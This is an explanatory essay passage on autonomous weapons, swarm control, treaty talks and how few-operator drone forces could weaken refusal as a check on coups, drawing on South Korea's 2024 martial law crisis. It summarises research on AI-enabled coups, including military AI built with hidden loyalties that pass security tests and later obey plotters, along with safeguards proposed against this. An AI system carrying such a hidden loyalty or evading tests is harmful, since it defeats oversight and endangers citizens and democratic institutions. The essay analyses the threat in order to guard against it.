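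The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, goes further. Bloomberg obtained the doctrine and described it in an article that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

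The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine passage is in a chapter on the future, so this can be true today even if the passage describes where the Pentagon wants to go. If the Pentagon wants to keep its promise, the updated directive is an obvious place to put it in writing. The 2023 version does not require a person to approve every attack.

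Rules on weapons may also fail to cover the earlier step of choosing targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose software reduces 5,000 buildings to a list of 40, and an officer approves each of the 40. The officer is in the loop for every strike but has never seen why the software left out the other 4,960, or which of them it nearly included. Automation bias could then affect the whole list, even though a person approved each target.

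Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### The talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and by requiring human supervision.

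These limits closely resemble those of mission approval, so the ICRC does not insist that a person approve every shot at every kind of target. A swarm could search a small, empty area for radars, for example. The ICRC's proposed ban would matter most for attacks on infantry, because a swarm could not be left to decide which people were soldiers.

States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

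The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

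The parties did agree that a group of government experts would develop an instrument over the next two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Three days later, its president told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, in *ICRC president*).

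The parties have moved from discussion to drafting, but the countries that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument. That is more states than are party to the convention, and the Assembly can act by majority vote. A treaty made there would avoid the veto, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the main developers of these weapons might stay out.

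Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check. Whether a drone waits for approval may depend only on a software setting. A UN report in 2021 described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but their maker disputes this, and it was impossible to tell from the wreckage. Inspectors would need records from the operator's equipment, which governments are unlikely to hand over during a war.

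### Is group approval still human control?

Swarms make control harder because the machines affect each other's behaviour. Maaike Verbruggen, an arms control researcher, argued in *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) that control depends on the swarm's task as well as on how people give it orders, and that using swarms in targeting could make it difficult to comply with the law of war. Unexpected behaviour may cause a swarm mapping a minefield to miss a mine, or an armed swarm to kill the wrong people.

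*Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that people would usually command a swarm as a whole, because steering each member would defeat the swarm's purpose. The OFFSET commanders and Swarmer's operators gave orders this way. Human control then has to come mostly from the order, the limits on it and the ability to stop the swarm.

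Supporters of group approval say it can provide enough human control. Ekelhof has argued elsewhere that armed forces exercise control throughout the planning of an attack, not only when someone fires. Analysts study the target, lawyers review it, and planners choose the weapon and timing. An artillery officer who orders fire on a column of trucks does not inspect every driver, yet few people would deny that someone controlled the guns. A swarm approved after an hour's study of a known enemy formation could receive more human thought than a drone whose pilot has four seconds to decide.

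Critics answer that the officer at least knows which column the guns will hit. An operator who approves "armoured vehicles in this district until midnight" has approved a description. The software selects the objects that fit it, and the operator may never see some of the things the weapons destroy. Critics say that calling this human control makes the phrase meaningless, because the operator could not say afterwards why any particular vehicle was a target.

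The two sides often have different kinds of group approval in mind. Approving an attack on five tanks seen a minute ago on an open road is close to approving an attack on a single target, while approving attacks on every armoured vehicle in a district for six hours is much closer to leaving the decision to the machine. Group approval is more meaningful if the operator can see the whole group, the delay before the attack is short, and the weapons abort if the group breaks apart. Rules that allow or forbid "group approval" without setting such limits would treat the two cases alike.

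Some people doubt that human approval is the right aim, since a machine might make fewer mistakes. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, and that it does not act from fear or revenge. It also does not get tired. A drone that can wait for a closer look because nobody is aboard has an advantage over a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

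This is a claim about error rates, and researchers could in principle test it by showing people and software the same scenes, including decoys, wounded soldiers and civilians carrying tools. No such test under battlefield conditions seems to be public. Even a lower error rate per attack could lead to more mistakes if the number of attacks rose. Suppose human crews make mistakes in four of 100 attacks. If machines halve the error rate but carry out 400 attacks in the same time, they make eight mistakes. In its new doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", so the number of attacks could realistically rise.

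A person and a machine may also make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. The software could reject any target near a school or hospital, even if the operator approved it, and the operator could reject targets that look wrong to a human. This works only if both check each target, and an operator who gets three requests a minute has little chance to do so.

### Who answers for a swarm's mistake?

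Suppose an operator approves an attack by six drones on six ammunition trucks parked beside a block of flats. Each drone correctly calculates that its own explosion will break some windows, and all six attack. Together, the explosions bring down the building, because nobody had calculated their combined effect.

The Pentagon calls such an event an "unintended engagement". According to an older version of the directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the term covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The directive tells the Pentagon to make such events less likely but does not settle who is to blame when one occurs.

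Several people could be responsible, and each can point to a decision that somebody else made. The operator might have noticed the flats but had only 12 seconds per target. The commander chose to send a swarm and gave the operator 30 weapons. The programmers wrote a calculation for single explosions, and the officials who tested the software may never have tried six explosions at once.

The law requires the commander to judge the expected harm of the attack as a whole, so checking each drone separately would not be enough. If a reasonable commander would have foreseen the collapse, this commander probably failed in that duty. If testing revealed the danger and somebody withheld the result from the commander, much of the blame shifts to that person. If nobody could have foreseen the effect, it is harder to blame anybody, because serious war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Just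 Security also finds it unclear whether the commander in its example would be responsible if the swarm unlawfully hunted down the scattered tanks.

This uncertainty is one reason the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable weapons. It also gives armed forces a reason to write down, before an attack, who is responsible for which limits. Under the White House memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for AI. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places this accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

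The operator is the easiest person to blame because they are the last to press a button. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control absorbs the blame for a system's failure. A force could reduce the risk of blaming the operator unfairly by recording how many requests were waiting, what the operator saw and how long each decision took. If requests came in at three a minute for an hour, investigators should look first at whoever set the number of weapons.

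A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. No court convicted anybody aboard the Vincennes for shooting down Flight 655, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

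## Does a force that needs few people weaken the check on its commanders?

Soldiers can stop an unlawful attack by refusing to take part, whereas courts usually deal with one after it has happened. Such refusals protect a country's own citizens as well as its enemies. A president who wants to close parliament by force needs people to block the doors, and they may refuse.

One-to-many control could weaken this check. Rulers have always needed many people to fight for them, and an order that takes a thousand people to carry out fails if enough of them refuse. If four operators can direct an equally strong force, the ruler needs only four people who will obey.

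Each of those four can obstruct an order more than an ordinary soldier can. If one refuses, a quarter of the force stays on the ground, whereas one refusal among a thousand soldiers makes almost no difference. But the ruler can choose four people much more carefully than a thousand. Suppose one soldier in 20 would obey an order to attack parliament. An army of 4,000 then contains 200 who would obey, which is far too few for an operation that needs 1,000 people but more than enough for one that needs four.

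### Mass armies and political concessions

People can bargain with a ruler who needs them as soldiers. Aristotle linked Athenian democracy to the navy, in which poorer citizens rowed the warships. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned this into a general theory that societies tend to be more equal when they need a larger share of their people for war.

Railways allowed nineteenth-century states to move and feed mass armies, and precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than others did. They argue that governments that conscripted young men came under pressure to make the rich contribute too. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men from the age of 21, and from 19 if they had served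 in the war.

The link between mass armies and democracy is weak, however. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of people without giving them free elections, and North Korea has one of the world's largest armies for its population. Many European democracies ended conscription after the Cold War and remained democracies. Smaller armies may weaken citizens' bargaining power over decades, but soldiers' refusal to follow orders during a crisis can matter within hours.

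In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after being ordered to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. When four French generals seized Algiers in 1961, many of their conscripts heard President de Gaulle's appeal on transistor radios and refused to follow the generals. In Moscow in 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

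Refusal does not always stop an order from being carried out. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the troops went in anyway.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of all 300 lawmakers voted against it, so at least 151 of them had to get into the National Assembly to end it. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, and more than 200 soldiers entered around midnight, according to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog.

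*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how officers slowed the operation. Helicopters carrying troops needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, starting at 22:46, because nobody would give him a clear reason for the flight. The helicopters arrived at about 23:40, some 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have.

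Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the parliament building, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps advised that the orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though others did. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, sent soldiers to parliament but said he defied an order to drag lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024).

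At about one in the morning, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. That was 39 more than they needed, so the soldiers would have had to keep out or remove 40 of them to prevent a majority.

Won says the helicopters' delay gave enough lawmakers time to arrive. Thousands of civilians also helped by blocking military vehicles and getting lawmakers over the walls, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). The attempt was also "poorly-planned", according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*. It is hard to know whether the vote would have succeeded without the officers, but they clearly made it easier.

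Many people also obeyed. Won praises the police chief for not helping to arrest politicians, but the chief did send officers to the Assembly. Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court ruled he could not stay in office because he had carried out orders he knew were unlawful.

Several of the officers who helped stop the operation stalled rather than openly disobeying. They asked for a reason, waited for further instructions or did as little as possible. Stalling is much safer for a soldier than mutiny, and it worked because the operation had to succeed quickly. A drone does not stall unless somebody has programmed it to ask for confirmation.

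### The drones over Pyongyang

Yoon's government had less trouble with an earlier operation, in which it sent drones over the North Korean capital in October and November 2024. In June 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon had authorised the flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Court details plot to justify martial law* (2026). The court sentenced him and his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years in prison each.

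The Drone Operations Command had bypassed the normal chain of command and sent its plan straight to the president's office. The head of operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the mission, and other officers objected after the flights became public, but Kim continued. The court said there might have been more flights if the Joint Chiefs had not resisted, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Court links drone operation to martial law* (2026).

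Yoon says the flights were a response to rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had been sending south. The court rejected this, partly because the flights continued during a period of more than 20 days without balloons. In July 2026 he was appealing both this sentence and a life sentence for rebellion over martial law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

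The officers who objected could not ground the drones because the people flying them answered to somebody else, whereas the troops at parliament had commanders who could hold them back. The comparison is imperfect because an officer may accept a secret flight over an enemy capital more readily than an attack on the country's own parliament. There is also no sign that anyone flew several drones at once, but even with ordinary drones, a small unit in direct contact with the president could get around much of the military's resistance.

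### Generals who watch the video

New technology can also tempt commanders to bypass the people below them. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who watched two hours of live video from a Predator drone, ordered a strike on a compound and even chose the size of the bomb. In another case, a brigadier general watching a drone's video in Baghdad radioed a captain four levels below him to say where to put individual soldiers.

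Singer's main concern is bad decisions. A general who does a captain's job neglects his own, and video can make him overestimate what he knows. During a 2002 battle in Afghanistan, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan called for Americans to be there.

A general who skips a level of command also bypasses someone who might have objected. Suppose an unlawful order must pass through four officers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping it. It gets past all four 41 per cent of the time. If the general gives the order directly to the unit, only the unit can stop it, and if the general can task a swarm from a screen, there may be no unit that could refuse.

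Singer quotes Bing West, a retired Marine, who expected a president to ask one day why the chain of command needed 20 links. But the networks that let leaders direct troops from far away also let other people watch the operation. In the same Afghan battle, staff officers from Tampa to the Pentagon watched the video and called with questions and suggestions. The commander found this disruptive, but having so many viewers would make an unlawful attack harder to hide.

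### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument to AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials better than people can. A head of state could then replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey only him or her. Alternatively, the developers of military robots could build in a hidden loyalty, so that the robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup.

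In a third route, which is less about military machines, a few people at an AI company or in government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design.

Davidson and his co-authors think plotters could stage a coup without automating a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of the way. But the robots would have to work without human help, which requires much more autonomy than one-to-many control does. An operator who supervises 100 drones can still refuse to launch them, but this check disappears in the Forethought scenario because the robots have no operator.

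### How few people would it take?

The total staffing count from the earlier sections is a poor measure of this danger because it includes people whose work can wait. For example, a mechanic can't stop a coup tonight by refusing to repair a drone next week.

Suppose a plot needs 400 machines. One person can launch ten of them, and each machine needs five people for repairs and supply to stay in use for a month. Staffing one operator's or launcher's post around the clock also takes five people, as in the coastal patrol example.

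| People needed | One machine per operator | 100 machines per operator |
|---|---|---|
| First six hours | 440 | 44 |
| A month | 4,200 | 2,220 |

The higher control ratio cuts the number of people needed at the start by 90 per cent, from 440 to 44, but cuts the number needed for a month by only 47 per cent. If the force has 4,200 people and one in 20 would obey, the plotters have 210 helpers. Assuming those helpers have the right skills, there are enough of them to start at the higher ratio but not at the lower one, and too few to continue for a month.

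Six hours might be enough for a coup to succeed. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studies coups, argues that officers mostly join whichever side they expect to win. If the commanders using the machines appear to have won by morning, mechanics who would have refused to work the night before may go to work as usual.

The number of people needed also depends on the type of machine. If the 400 machines were small drones with 20-minute batteries, keeping them all in the air would take 20 battery changes a minute and far more than 40 people. Large drones that can fly for most of a day would need much less help.

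The machines must also be able to do the job. Armed drones could stop people from approaching a parliament or kill those inside, but they cannot lead 190 lawmakers away. Ukraine has found it hard to take and hold ground with robots alone. A plotter willing to kill needs fewer people than one who wants to make arrests, but those people may be less likely to obey.

The worry holds only if the machines need very few people during the first hours of a coup and can seize or paralyse a government before anyone else can react. Present combat systems are far from this. Swarmer's software usually requires one crew member per drone, so 400 drones would take about 400 people, not counting those who launch or repair them.

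### Who else could refuse?

Support workers can refuse to help with an operation only if they know what it is, and most of those who prepared Ukraine's Spiderweb raid did not know. A technician told to charge batteries for an exercise may learn only from later news reports that they were used in an attack.

Other services are harder to deceive, and they have weapons of their own. In Seoul, the deputy head of the intelligence service did not carry out Yoon's order to help with arrests. A plot that used only drones would still have faced the police, the rest of the army and whoever controlled the airspace. This check is weaker if every service buys the same machines and one office can control them all.

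Companies can also refuse. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. A supplier with that much power could stop a coup, but it could also stop a lawful defence or help the plotters.

Rulers have long relied on small, loyal forces. Roman emperors had the Praetorian Guard, and Saddam Hussein had the Republican Guard. Such forces can protect a ruler from the regular army, but they also have leverage over him, and the Praetorians murdered several emperors. Four operators who control most of a country's firepower would be in a similar position. Fully autonomous machines would remove the risk of operators turning on the ruler, which is another reason the Forethought scenario is more worrying than one-to-many control.

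Cheap drones also help a ruler's opponents. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups bombed its bases with modified commercial drones. The army later obtained more drones and jammers of its own. Small states can also use cheap machines to resist stronger states, as Ukraine has in the Black Sea. But the ability to fight back is a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse orders, because fighting back may mean civil war.

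### Building refusal into the machines

Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to refuse unlawful orders. This is easiest in clear cases. For example, software could block armed flights over the capital unless several authorities had approved them. It is harder when the law itself is in dispute. South Korean presidents may declare martial law under some conditions. A military machine in Seoul on the night of Yoon's declaration would have had to accept or refuse orders within minutes, but the Constitutional Court did not rule on the declaration until April 2025.

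Somebody also has to protect the rule, because drones need frequent software updates and whoever approves them could remove the block. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want independent tests for hidden loyalties and several suppliers for the most important systems.

Another proposal is to divide control so that no small group commands enough machines to stage a coup. One way is to require approval from two people who answer to different superiors. If both answer to the defence minister, the minister can choose two who will agree. In war, a second approval may also cause delays, and an enemy could disable the force by killing one of the people who must approve. A country could limit these problems by requiring the second approval only for operations at home.

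Keeping records of commands where the commander cannot alter them would help establish afterwards what was ordered. Yoon's lawyers deny that he used the words "drag them out", while Kwak testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors, according to The Korea Times (2024). An automatic record could have settled the dispute. Such records might also deter people who think a plot could fail, but they would do little to deter plotters who expect to control the courts soon.

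The American memorandum on military AI places accountability inside the chain of command. This offers little protection when an unlawful order comes from the top, so at least one of the people who can block an update, withhold approval or read the records has to be outside that chain.
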